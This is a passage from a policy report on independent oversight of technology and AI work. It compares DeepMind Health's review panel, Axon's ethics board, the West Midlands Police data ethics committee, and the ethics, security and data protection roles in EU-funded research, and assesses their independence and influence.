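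The shortage weakens the rules. A company that signs the EU code can go without an outside evaluator if it searches properly and finds none, and stricter tests of independence make this more likely. A long cooling-off period would also exclude some of the best candidates, who have often worked for AI companies. Uuk therefore proposes that the Commission accept experts who come straight from AI companies until 2 August 2028. After that, a conflict of interest with any developer in the previous 12 months would disqualify an expert.

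## Outside ethics panels at DeepMind Health and Axon

Technology companies appointed outsiders to judge their work years before OpenAI and Anthropic let evaluators into their offices. The work of two such panels is well documented. DeepMind Health, the medical arm of Google's AI company DeepMind, had a panel of Independent Reviewers from 2016 to 2018. Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an AI Ethics Board from 2018 to 2022. Neither panel had a veto. Both were created by companies, unlike the standing committee at West Midlands Police, which belongs to a public body.

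### DeepMind and the Royal Free's patient records

In 2015 DeepMind began working with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), on an app called Streams. The app alerts doctors and nurses when blood tests suggest acute kidney injury, which has few early symptoms. Streams did not use AI, but DeepMind wanted real data to test it. That October and November, the Royal Free gave DeepMind five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million patients.

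DeepMind announced the review panel in February 2016, when it launched DeepMind Health, and *New Scientist* criticised the data sharing in April. These dates support DeepMind's (2017) statement that it invited the reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism", although Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* describes the panel as a result of the controversy. Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament who chaired the panel, explains in the Trust & Technology Initiative's *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that DeepMind expected criticism because people worried about Google getting even more data. The panel came too late to question the data transfer itself, which had happened a few months earlier.

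Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, chose all nine members of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel. He had not known any of them, and he said he wanted people who would "yell at us". They included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, and Eileen Burbidge, a venture capitalist. In its first annual report, the panel (2017) called its access "almost unfettered". The reviewers elected their chair, set their own agenda and hired whichever experts they wanted. They signed no non-disclosure agreement and could speak freely to the press. Their only obligation was to publish a report each year.

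DeepMind did not pay the reviewers, but it gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind agreed to the increase. The panel still cost far less than the lightest AI company audit that Brundage and colleagues describe.

These terms gave the reviewers more freedom to publish than OpenAI gave its assessors in 2026. They were also easier to offer, because the reviewers needed to see contracts, letters and software but could judge how DeepMind protected medical records without reading the records themselves. An evaluator at OpenAI may have to read the hazardous material itself.

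### The regulator's ruling and the panel's first report

The panel published its first report in July 2017, within two days of a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. The panel and the ICO had both examined the Royal Free transfer, but they asked different questions about it.

The panel hired a law firm, Mills & Reeve, to advise on whether DeepMind had broken the law. The lawyers saw unredacted documents and concluded that DeepMind was only a data processor, meaning it handled the records on the Royal Free's behalf. They found no evidence that it had violated its agreements with the Royal Free or breached confidence. As the data controller, the Royal Free was legally responsible for the use of patient data in testing. The reviewers said they would not comment further on that.

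The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2017) reports that the ICO found the Royal Free in breach of the Data Protection Act on several counts, including failing to tell patients adequately how it would use their data. The ICO did not fine the hospital (A&O Shearman, *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, 2017) but asked it to sign an undertaking. Patient Safety Learning's *Royal Free* (2017) lists the terms, which required the hospital to establish a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would respect patients' confidentiality in future trials, complete a privacy impact assessment and commission an outside audit. The ICO would see the audit and could publish it.

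The two conclusions are compatible, because the ICO also treated DeepMind as a processor. But the panel did not address whether anyone should have sent DeepMind the records, which many patients would have wanted to know. The reviewers were reasonably cautious, because they did not want to prejudice the ICO's investigation, but their terms did not stop them from asking whether DeepMind should have accepted so much data. They also called for a way to test software without compromising patient information. medConfidential, a British group that campaigns for medical privacy, objected that such methods already existed and that DeepMind had not used them.

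The reviewers may also have struggled to understand the technology. Quartz reported after their press briefing that they did not seem entirely sure how DeepMind used AI on health data.

### Which body changed DeepMind's conduct

The original agreement was between the Royal Free and Google UK, and the panel criticised it as unclear. In November 2016, after months of bad press but before either body reported, DeepMind and the hospital replaced it with one that the panel called much improved. The reviewers may have pressed for the change in private, but their report mentions only the press criticism.

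DeepMind made its clearest admission on the day of the ICO's ruling, when it said it had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and of the rules on patient data. "We got that wrong and we need to do better," it said. The ICO ruled only against the hospital, but the ruling also affected DeepMind, which could not run Streams there without the hospital's data. DeepMind later appointed an experienced person to lead its information governance. The outside audit, published in 2018, found the hospital's use of Streams lawful but called for improvements. DeepMind's *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams* acknowledges three recommendations for DeepMind itself.

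The panel's influence is easiest to see in the Streams app. In 2017 the panel hired Hu-Tech, a consultancy that studies how people use equipment. Hu-Tech recommended that Streams warn users when they lost signal, and that DeepMind improve a button asking "Will you see this person". DeepMind developed the warning and replaced the button's yes-or-no answer with three options. The panel then sent Hu-Tech back to review the changes. Few outside observers get to check changes like these. However, DeepMind might have made them anyway, since it had more than 100 doctors and nurses testing the app.

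The reviewers were less thorough about security. Their consultants, First Base Technologies, found 11 vulnerabilities, ten minor and one of medium severity. A year later DeepMind said other design choices already reduced the risks. It was still planning some fixes, and one fix depended on changes to outside software. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) nevertheless wrote that DeepMind had dealt with the issues, and saw no need for another security audit that year.

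Credit for DeepMind's work with the public is harder to assign. The panel had complained that DeepMind did too little to explain its links with Google, and the ICO had faulted the hospital for not informing patients. In August 2017, a month after both reports, DeepMind began a programme of interviews, focus groups and workshops. The panel called public engagement the area of "most radical transformation", though it still wanted a clearer account of the relationship with Google.

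The press and the regulator seem to have influenced the handling of patient data more than the panel did. The panel mattered more on questions the regulator was not asking, such as whether a tired doctor might misread a button.

### The move to Google

In its second report, in June 2018, the panel asked how DeepMind Health would make money and who could overrule its managers. DeepMind's website promised that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", but its breast-screening project planned to use a Google cloud service. The panel thought the cloud was secure but wanted DeepMind to explain what "connected" meant. It also asked what would happen if Alphabet, Google's parent company, told DeepMind Health to break a promise. It recommended that DeepMind find a way to keep its public commitments in force even if its leadership changed or its owners decided otherwise.

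The same report announced new terms for the panel. DeepMind would pay each reviewer £6,157 a year, which the panel had suggested because it could not keep relying on unpaid work. DeepMind's head of applied AI would have the final say on new members. The panel would also give DeepMind at least five working days to respond before publishing anything outside its annual report. These terms made the panel a little more dependent on the company, though they did not give DeepMind editorial control.

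The panel had little time to work under these terms. In November 2018, Hassabis, Suleyman and King announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. A spokesperson said the panel was "unlikely to be the right structure" for a global effort, according to a Financial Times report reprinted in BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*. The following April, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was closing the panel after considering a reorganisation, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*. Members had reportedly questioned their access to information and the power of their recommendations, although in 2017 they had described their access as "almost unfettered".

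Julia Powles, a researcher at New York University, said the move proved that DeepMind's promise about Google had been meaningless without a contract behind it. Huppert, whose term as chair had ended, was confident that Google would handle the data properly because the hospitals still controlled it. The law and the hospitals' contracts did continue to apply, and the ICO said it expected the measures from its audits to stay in place. But the panel had existed to hold DeepMind to a higher standard than the law, and nobody took over that job. Medical Device Network reported that Google had announced no plans to set up a similar panel or publish its NHS contracts, as DeepMind had done.

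Google was having trouble with its own outside advisers at the time. Walker (2019) announced a new council on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. Time reports that it had eight members, that one declined the invitation within a week, and that Google's staff petitioned against another. This was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. According to The Week's *Why Google has dropped its AI ethics board*, nearly 2,500 employees wanted her removed, partly over comments about transgender people. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had reviewed anything. Suleyman had also picked his own reviewers, without a comparable revolt, so letting a company choose its advisers does not always fail. But no independent body had appointed Google's council, so none could defend the choice when employees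 objected.

### Axon's board and face recognition

Axon set up its AI Ethics Board in April 2018 and promised one or two public reports a year on the board's work, according to Biometric Update. The company was considering face recognition for its body cameras. *Police Body Cameras Could Get Facial Recognition Technology* (Segarra, 2018) describes a backlash from more than 40 civil rights, technology and other groups before the board had met.

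Axon committed to consulting the board but not to following its advice. The board had one useful protection in that it did not rely on Axon's staff. Policing Project's *Axon AI ethics Board* explains that the Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school, organised the board's meetings and research and produced its reports. The group's founder, Barry Friedman, also sat on the board.

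The Axon board's first report, in June 2019, ran to 42 pages. Government Technology's *Axon Decides Against Facial Recognition for Body Cameras* says the board then had 11 members, with expertise ranging from computer science to law enforcement. The board distinguished face matching, which identifies a person by comparing a face with a database, from software that only detects a face or spots the same face again in a video. It concluded that face recognition was not yet reliable enough for body cameras. Its members were particularly worried that the technology performed unequally across races and genders, and they called on Axon not to develop face-matching products.

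Axon agreed the same day. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, said that the technology raised serious ethical concerns and had technical limitations on body cameras. According to Complex, he promised only that Axon would not sell face matching on its cameras "at this time". The board had also left open whether such a product could ever be justified, and it expected to return to the question. In December 2025, more than three years after most of the board had resigned, police in the Canadian city of Edmonton began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition.

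### The Taser drone

In 2022 Axon consulted the board about a pilot programme for drones armed with Tasers. According to members quoted in Input, the original idea was that police would use a drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The board voted against the pilot. The Washington Examiner's *Company ethics board members resign over plan to arm drones with Tasers* reports that the board said Axon had not considered all the possible safety risks.

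A few weeks later, in May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. In early June, Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings. This plan went far beyond the one the board had rejected, because Axon would station drones in schools and other potential targets and surround them with cameras that could stream live video. Board members had "pleaded with the company to pull back" before the announcement, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022).

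Smith said he went ahead because the drone could save lives and the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety. In Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, Friedman replied that Axon would need a couple of years to produce anything, so no emergency justified "jumping over the head of the board". Friedman has the better argument, because asking the board first would have delayed the public debate by a few weeks at most and need not have delayed the drone at all.

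On 6 June nine members, about three-quarters of the board, announced their resignations, saying they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". The Washington Examiner gives the board's size as 12, while Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) gives it as 13. Axon paused the project and said it had meant its announcement to start a conversation. Smith said it was unfortunate that the members had withdrawn before Axon had "heard or had a chance to address their technical questions". That is hard to reconcile with the earlier vote, unless he meant questions about the larger plan, which Axon had never properly presented to the board.

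Axon later formed a new advisory group, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. The company also bought a military drone maker, according to the headline of Reilly's article *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*.

### Advice without a veto

Sceptics can argue that a panel without a veto has no effect, and the drone announcement supports that argument. The board voted against a small pilot, and Smith responded within weeks by announcing a much bigger plan. He also broke Axon's promise to consult, according to Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022).

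The face recognition decision, by contrast, suggests that the board had some influence. Axon was considering the product, the board advised against it, and Axon held back. Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) still credits the board with influencing some of the company's decisions. The departing members had an interest in believing this, but they had little reason to flatter Axon as they resigned.

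The board may deserve only part of the credit for Axon's 2019 decision. Dozens of groups had objected before the board met, and if the technology worked badly on body cameras, Axon had a commercial reason to wait. Axon also had not yet sold the product it gave up. The drone was different because Smith wanted it and said so publicly. The two decisions suggest that advice works best when a company is undecided or has little to lose, and that a company is most likely to overrule its advisers on the projects its leaders care about most. A panel can still do plenty of useful work within those limits.

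A veto might not have prevented the announcement either, since Smith was willing to break a promise to consult. But it would have made the breach clearer, and a contract might have let the board enforce the veto.

### Resignation as a sanction

The drone affair might suggest that resignation is an adviser's only real power. The members had tried a vote and a private plea, and neither stopped Smith. Axon paused the project when nine of them resigned.

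Axon also faced protests on social media. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, thanked both the protesters and the board members who resigned (EFF, 2022). One of its own lawyers was among those members, so it had no obvious reason to play down the resignations. The protests and resignations came within days of each other, so nobody can say which persuaded Axon.

The 2019 decision is better evidence against the claim, because Axon followed the board's advice without any member resigning. The board had published a detailed report, which Axon would have had to reject publicly to decide otherwise. A panel can publish criticism every year, whereas the nine members who resigned in June 2022 had no further say in whether Axon restarted the drone project or in what it did about face recognition.

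Resigning would have given DeepMind's reviewers less leverage. They were worried about the company's ties to Google, but walking out over the move would only have ended a panel that Google was going to close anyway. Resignation puts pressure on a company that wants to keep its advisers or avoid the embarrassment of losing them.

Resignation also works much better when the public can learn the reason for it. Smith had already announced the drones, so the Axon members could explain their objections without revealing a secret. If he had quietly continued the project, members bound by a confidentiality agreement could have said little more than that they disagreed with the company. An ethics adviser on secret AI research would be in the same position, and should get written permission before starting work to say publicly that they left over a safety disagreement, even if the details have to stay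 secret.

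## The data ethics committee of West Midlands Police

Since 2019 West Midlands Police, the force for Birmingham and the surrounding area, has submitted AI projects to an outside ethics committee. The committee publishes most of its papers, and it has outlasted the company-created panels at DeepMind Health and Axon. Much of the work it reviews uses sensitive data. The force's Data Analytics Lab, a team of data scientists set up in 2018, uses crime records, intelligence reports and other personal data to forecast where crime will happen and sometimes who will commit it.

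### Who appoints the committee and who decides

The committee advises the Chief Constable, who runs the force, and the Police and Crime Commissioner, an elected official who holds the Chief Constable to account. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *West Midlands Police's Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019) says this advice will be independent and will cover ethical issues arising from the Lab's work. Neither has to follow the advice, and the Chief Constable decides whether officers use a tool.

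The Commissioner's office appointed the chair, Marion Oswald of Northumbria University, and provides the secretariat. The members are volunteers, including lawyers, computer scientists, philosophers and lay people, and they sit alongside representatives of the police and the Commissioner. In *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI*, Oswald (2022) calls the committee's existence "precarious" because it has no legal status of its own and depends on political support and funding. Volunteers cannot lose a fee for being critical, but a hostile Commissioner could presumably close the committee.

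A project can reach the committee at any stage from an idea to a finished tool. The Lab presents it, sometimes with the officer who will be responsible for its use, and the members then discuss it without the presenters. The committee can advise approval, approval with minor or major amendments, or rejection. It can also ask for more information or, if the police have already acted on the Lab's research, advise whether to continue or change course.

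The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2020) show the committee using some of these options on 1 July 2020. The Lab reported that it had dropped a model linking community tensions to violence because it found no usable link in the data, and the members commended it for doing so. They asked for major amendments to a plan to map "county lines" networks, in which gangs exploit people to move drugs around the country, because the plan risked criminalising exploited children. They also asked how the Lab had checked a forecast of knife-crime hotspots for bias and what officers would do in the areas it identified.

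The committee meets in private, but the Commissioner's office publishes most minutes and briefing papers, leaving out sensitive topics. It can be this open because members work from descriptions of the data and methods, which need not identify anyone.

### The serious-violence model

The committee's hardest test came from the National Data Analytics Solution, a project funded by the Home Office to build data tools for police forces across the country. The project's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019) describes a model that would score everyone known to the police on their risk of committing a first serious offence with a gun or knife in the next 24 months. The developers used records from four forces, including West Midlands. The model's inputs included how often a person had offended, appeared in an intelligence report or been a victim of crime, and how closely they were linked to people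 charged with serious violence.

By November 2019, when this briefing went to the committee, the developers considered the model nearly ready for use, which is late to be asking whether police should have such a model. They argued that it would barely affect anyone's privacy, since the police already held the data. According to Oswald, the committee has often taken a different view of such tools, holding that a prediction about someone is itself new personal data and that other agencies may act on it.

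A later evaluation of the committee, *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024), includes a police interviewee's account of what happened next. The developers believed their predictions were 54% reliable, and the committee kept telling them that this was not good enough. The code then turned out to contain an error, and the true figure was much lower.

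In July 2020 the committee advised against going ahead. According to Oswald, the main reasons were that there were too few safeguards against coercive police action based on the scores and that the model's precision was 38% at best. Precision is the share of flagged people who do what the model predicts, so the police would have been wrong about at least 62 of every 100 people flagged. The 38% may be the corrected version of the 54%, but neither study connects the two figures.

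Oswald and colleagues do not say who found the coding error. It was probably somebody on the project, since the committee worked from briefing papers and had no power to demand more. The committee therefore deserves credit for objecting to a weak result, even when the error made it look better than it was, but probably not for finding the error. Its persistence may have led the developers to recheck their work, though no one has said so.

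It is also unclear how much the committee's objections contributed to the decision to shelve the model. After describing both the objections and the error, the interviewee said "we did shelve that project partly as a result of that". Oswald and colleagues take this as evidence that the committee's concerns were part of the reason. That is a fair reading, but the model performed so much worse than the developers had thought that they might well have shelved it whatever the committee said.

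In a briefing for the committee's November 2021 meeting, the National Data Analytics Solution (2022) described the model as paused. Its modern slavery model, by contrast, had received the committee's support. The force remained interested in predicting violence. *Serious Violence Precursors* (West Midlands Police, 2023) describes a new project that the Lab brought to the committee in 2023 to identify the events that lead people into serious violence.

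### What the committee changed

Oswald's 2022 study covers the 18 projects the committee reviewed between April 2019 and September 2020, and draws its themes from the published minutes. For the 2024 evaluation, she and her colleagues also interviewed ten committee members, six police and Lab staff, and ten community representatives, and looked at two of the Lab's tools.

The best-documented change concerns a model that estimates whether a known offender will move on to high-harm crime within two years. After the committee raised concerns, the Lab removed records of stop-and-searches that had found nothing. Such records may reflect whom officers choose to stop more than who commits crime. The briefing papers confirm the removal, and a police interviewee said it did not make the model less accurate. The committee also asked whether the remaining data could indirectly reveal a person's ethnicity.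 The Lab tested this and reported that the data could not.

Some of the committee's influence comes before a meeting. Lab staff said they warn officers who propose a project how the committee is likely to react. One police interviewee could not think of a recommendation they had ignored. Another complained that finished tools were sitting unused because colleagues were waiting for the committee's permission, which it has no authority to give. The complaint is better evidence of influence than the first interviewee's remark, because it came from someone who wanted the committee to have less influence. It also suggests that advice can work much like a veto if staff are reluctant to go ahead without approval.

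The offender model also shows what the committee can miss. Between September 2021 and April 2022, the model's accuracy was 92% but its precision was only 38%. Both figures can be right because few offenders move on to high-harm crime. The published rates imply that about 54 of every 1,000 offenders would do so. The model would flag roughly 40 of them, along with 66 people who would not, but its accuracy would still be high because it would correctly leave nearly everyone else unflagged.

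The committee had rejected the serious-violence model at the same level of precision, yet its minutes record no comment on the offender model's decline. It might have had good reason to treat the two differently, since the offender model covered people who already had a record, offender managers made little use of it, and the Lab was rebuilding it with better early results. But the minutes do not show that anyone considered these points, and volunteers who meet every three months can easily miss one number in a technical paper.

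### What the committee does not see

The committee may never hear of a tool again once it is in use. Oswald and colleagues found no clear procedure for returning live projects to the committee, and no public record of whether the force had followed each piece of advice. One member hoped that no stalled project was quietly going ahead but "wouldn't want to put [their] house on it".

The committee also struggles to find out what the police will do with a prediction. The Lab's data scientists build the tools but do not control how officers use them, and the officers who could explain often change jobs. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2024) for March record the chair asking whether a senior officer would attend future meetings. Some police interviewees thought the committee was straying into decisions that belonged to the Chief Constable,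 and mentioned a review of a drone project that turned into a debate about whether police should use drones at all. But the committee can hardly avoid such questions, because the harm done by a wrong prediction depends on whether an officer responds with an offer of help or with a search.

The Lab also has difficulty understanding the committee. Its staff are not in the room for the final discussion, and the advice may come back as one of the set options without an explanation. Staff have occasionally tried to infer the members' concerns from the minutes and got them wrong. Oswald and colleagues suggest letting staff back in at the end of the meeting to hear the reasons, which would take almost no effort.

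A police interviewee also said that they had to "rewrite or not accept" the outcomes of one review because the language was inaccurate. The Lab can ask for factual corrections to the minutes, and the interviewee may have been describing only such a correction. If the police rewrote the advice itself, they had some editorial control that readers of the published minutes could not detect.

Relying on volunteers limits who takes part. The committee recruited statisticians and data scientists after early attempts to explain the models to everyone else failed, and some members now leave the technical questions to them. It has had less success recruiting people from the communities the tools affect most. None of the ten community representatives had been involved in its work, and most did not know it existed.

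### How far the evaluations can be trusted

Oswald chaired the committee when she wrote the first study, and two of the researchers on the second were members. They acknowledge the risk of bias. In the second study, colleagues with no link to the committee chose the interviewees from the committee and the Lab and analysed what they said. The researchers could not see one working tool because it was confidential, and they could not have obtained security vetting to see live data within the six months they had.

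Studies of this kind can trace a change to a piece of advice, especially where documents and interviews agree, as they do about the stop-and-search records, but they cannot show what the Lab would have done without the committee. The Lab dropped the community-tensions model without being advised to, so it could evidently stop a bad project itself, although its staff knew they would have to face the committee. The studies could also underestimate the committee's influence, because the minutes will not record an idea that an officer abandons after a warning from the Lab.

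A comparison with a force that had no committee would help. It would be easier, though, for the Lab to record its plans for each project before the committee meets, so that someone could later compare them with what the Lab did. Neither study had such records.

### The panel today

The committee still exists, under the name Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel. The June minutes in the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2024) report that the re-elected Commissioner, Simon Foster, wanted to make the panel a core function of his office. The office had just avoided a merger with the regional mayor's office because Foster won a court case.

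Oswald and colleagues had recommended an annual report, and the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* gives several examples of the panel's influence. After panel members raised concerns about a chatbot that answers calls to 101, the police non-emergency number, the force began telling callers that they were not speaking to a real person and gave them a way to reach one. The panel also worried about false results from a model that predicts which people involved in stalking cases will later commit or suffer high-harm crime, and asked to see the model again after further work.

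The annual report presents the 2024 evaluation as praise and omits its criticisms. It also says that new terms of reference have strengthened the panel's independence, while announcing that the Commissioner's own chief executive has joined the panel. That appointment may give the panel more influence inside the office, but it does not make the panel more independent.

The panel's papers are part of the public record of the force's AI. When someone asked in 2025 for details of its AI projects, West Midlands Police referred them to the panel's web page and said it was using four machine learning models. But the panel can review only what it is given. The AI Incident Database's *West Midlands Police* entry describes reports that the force used false information from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, to help justify banning Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters from a match in November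 2025. The information concerned an earlier match that never took place. It is unclear whether the panel had reviewed Copilot. A review system designed around the Lab's own projects could easily miss a tool that any officer can open on a computer.

Other forces have begun to set up similar bodies. University of Northampton's *West Mercia Police (Office for Police and Crime Commissioner)* lists a Data Ethics Forum at the neighbouring force, with a membership dating from October 2025, and one West Midlands member told the evaluators that they were using what they had learned to develop their own ethics committee. There was less progress nationally. In the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Data Ethics Committee minutes and advice* (2023), a member complained that central government was not providing leadership. Oswald thinks a national scheme would need clear rules on which projects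 to review and a way to audit whether forces had followed the advice. It would also need many more qualified volunteers if each of the 43 forces in England and Wales had its own committee, so regional committees may be more realistic.

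## Ethics advisers, security officers and data protection officers in EU-funded research

In research funded by the European Union, the grant contract can require a project to have both an independent ethics adviser and a security officer, whereas the West Midlands panel has no legal status of its own. Many of the organisations that receive the money must also have a data protection officer, whose independence is protected by law. Even so, it can be hard for the public to find out what an ethics adviser wrote. When a German campaigner asked for this information about iBorderCtrl, an EU project to detect lies at borders with AI, he spent almost five years in a dispute over access and still received a partly redacted answer.

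### How a project comes to need an adviser or a security officer

Under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, applicants first complete a table of ethics issues, including personal data, animal experiments and AI, and explain how they will handle any that apply. Ethics experts then screen the proposal on behalf of the European Commission, the EU's executive. They look for "serious or complex" issues, which European Commission (2022) slides define by four criteria: a threat to fundamental rights, a risk of significant harm, widespread ethical debate about the field, or grave doubts that the researchers can manage the risks.

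Proposals with such issues go to a fuller assessment by at least four outside experts. One example in *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (Fernandez-Ranada, 2026) is research that profiles people or tracks their location. At either stage, the experts can require an independent ethics adviser or a board of three or more. The requirement becomes part of the grant agreement, so a consortium (the organisations that share a grant) would break its contract by ignoring it.

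At most about a tenth of Horizon Europe projects had to appoint an ethics adviser. According to the European Commission's *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2023), 57% of eligible proposals raised at least one ethics issue, but only about 10% of signed projects had received conditional clearance, the outcome that adds specific requirements, and not all of those requirements involve an adviser. The previous programme, Horizon 2020, attached requirements to ethics issues more routinely. Horizon Europe relies on applicants' own declarations unless an issue is serious or complex, which reduces paperwork but depends on applicants recognising ethics issues in their own projects.

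*Security Appraisal* (Misiak, 2026) describes a parallel procedure for security. Applicants again assess their own proposals first. If the Commission has marked the research topic as security-sensitive, as it has for most topics in the civil security part of the programme, the proposal goes straight to scrutiny by the Commission and national security experts. Other proposals go to this scrutiny only if an initial screening finds a likely problem. According to Horizonte Europa (2023), a Spanish information service on the programme, there are 58 national experts, who usually work for a security authority or a ministry.

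The security scrutiny can clear a proposal, restrict who sees certain results, require the project to treat some results as classified, or reject the proposal as too sensitive to fund. Ethics experts can reject a proposal only after a second assessment, which is reserved for exceptional cases.

The two procedures also cover different kinds of misuse. Security experts consider whether criminals or terrorists could exploit the results. Ethics experts consider other misuse, and Fernandez-Ranada gives the example of surveillance technology that could curtail civil liberties. This division makes sense because interior ministry officials may be good at foreseeing how terrorists would use a border scanner but less good at foreseeing how a ministry like theirs could misuse it.

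### The ethics adviser's duties and independence

According to the European Commission's *Ethics Advisors and Ethics Advisory Boards* (2023), an ethics adviser assesses the ethics of the work, recommends changes and, if the ethics review required the appointment, reports to the Commission or the agency that manages the grant. The review sets the subjects and dates of the reports. An adviser might have to submit the first one in the third or sixth month, before researchers recruit any participants, and then one each year. The reports count as deliverables, which are the documents and other products that a consortium must submit to its funder.

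The adviser must not have any financial, professional or family tie that could compromise the work. The October 2023 slides list further disqualifications, including having helped to prepare the proposal or collaborating substantially with the department involved. The rules are less clear about whether someone from another department of the same university could serve. The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) said that the adviser should be external to the host institution. One passage of the 2023 guidance requires independence only from the project and the department, but another warns against recruiting from the partners' home institutions. The stricter rule is better, because even departments that never work together may answer to the same vice-chancellor, who has an interest in securing the grant.

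The adviser does rather poorly on the four tests of independence. The consortium both chooses and pays the adviser. The University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026) explains that the fee can come out of the project's budget, though the Commission's guidance says it should not depend on any ethical outcome. The guidance has no rule against replacing an adviser who proves difficult. Advisers may not reveal anything about the project without written approval from the consortium or the funder.

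An EU ethics adviser is much better placed to escalate a problem than Transluce, whose route for complaints about OpenAI ends with a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A confidentiality agreement may not stop an adviser from reporting ethical misconduct directly to the Commission, which funds the research, and the adviser can recommend that the Commission investigate. The Commission can then send in its own experts, or amend, reduce or end the grant.

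Within the project, though, the consortium can reject the advice. The guidance says that advisers must at times be able to apply "mandatory or regulatory powers", but does not specify them, and it leaves legal responsibility for compliance with the consortium. An adviser who wants to stop an experiment therefore has to persuade either the researchers or the Commission. The guidance seems to address this danger when it warns that the adviser must not become "a symbolic cipher".

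The adviser also serves both the researchers and the funder, whose interests differ. The *Ethics guidance* of the European Research Council, which funds individual scientists, says that an adviser helps researchers manage ethics and gives the funder some assurance. A researcher who is unsure whether her consent forms are adequate may hesitate to ask someone who reports to her funder. The Commission's guidance tells consortia to encourage staff to raise issues in the knowledge that the adviser will be discreet, but an adviser who finds misconduct cannot promise to keep it from the Commission.

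For projects that need only informal help, the experts may recommend an ethics mentor instead. A mentor can be a senior colleague from the same department, usually works unpaid and does not have to report to the Commission. This arrangement suits projects such as a historian's interviews with pensioners. If a consortium mentions its mentor in public, it should make clear that the mentor is not an outside observer.

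### What the security staff control

A project that uses or produces classified information must appoint a project security officer and a security advisory board. The European Commission's template for the security section of the grant agreement, *Information on Security Issues (Security Section)* (2022), makes the officer responsible for ensuring that everyone follows the rules for handling EU classified information. The board has an odd number of members, at least three, who may be outside reviewers or people who would use the finished technology, such as police officers. They check the project's deliverables for sensitive content and propose whether to classify or declassify it.

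Horizon Europe can fund work classified as RESTRICTED, CONFIDENTIAL or SECRET, but TOP SECRET work is too sensitive for the programme. CONFIDENTIAL and SECRET work requires security clearance for the organisations and individual staff involved. Below these classified levels is the "sensitive" category, which covers trade secrets and unclassified security information, such as the weaknesses of an airport's defences.

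Under the European Commission's rules on classified grants, the granting authority (the Commission or its agency) decides how secret a document is, rather than the officer or the board. The consortium needs written approval to change the list of classified results or of the organisations that may see them. An organisation may appear on the list as a "blind contributor", which supplies material for a document that it may not read.

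The template does not specify who pays the security staff. The officer probably works for one of the partners, which would cover the salary, perhaps with grant money. Who pays matters less for a security officer than for an ethics adviser, because the officer applies the funder's rules and the funder can overrule a lenient decision. The greater risk is excessive caution, because the consortium may lose its grant if the officer lets a secret out, but the officer is unlikely to face any penalty for keeping an adviser waiting for a document.

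Suppose a consortium is training an AI system to find weapons in airport body scans. The ethics adviser wants to know whether it raises false alarms more often for people with artificial limbs or religious head coverings. The test records would show this, but they also list the weapons the system missed, so the Commission has classified them as CONFIDENTIAL. The adviser needs clearance and a place on the list of authorised readers before the security officer can give her a copy. If nobody planned for this before the project began, the trials may be over before she can read the records.

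The template offers an easier solution, since it lets a consortium split one deliverable into parts with different classification levels. The consortium can put the false alarms in a part that the adviser may read and keep the missed weapons in the classified part. This works at the airport because the adviser has little need to know which knife got through. It would not have worked in the pathogen test described at the start of the report, where the dangerous answers were themselves the evidence. The airport adviser should still ask someone with clearance to confirm that her part includes every false alarm.

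### Data protection officers

A project that handles personal data may involve a third overseer, the data protection officer. The July 2021 edition of the European Commission's self-assessment guide lists data protection officers among the colleagues applicants should consult. These officers work for an organisation rather than a single project, and their position comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

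Article 37 of the GDPR requires every public body, except courts acting in their judicial role, to have a data protection officer, so a public university will normally have one. It also requires one in organisations whose core work involves monitoring people on a large scale or processing large amounts of especially sensitive data, such as health records. The officer may be an employee or a contractor. Under Article 39, officers advise the organisation, monitor its compliance with data protection law and cooperate with the national data protection authority.

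Article 38 of the GDPR protects the independence of data protection officers. The organisation must involve the officer early and provide resources and access to the data. It may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. An organisation that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

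The organisation pays its data protection officer and can reject the officer's advice. An officer who thinks a research database is unlawful cannot shut it down, but can contact the national authority, which has that power. Officers owe a duty of secrecy, so they cannot normally take their concerns to the press.

#### Two rulings on dismissal

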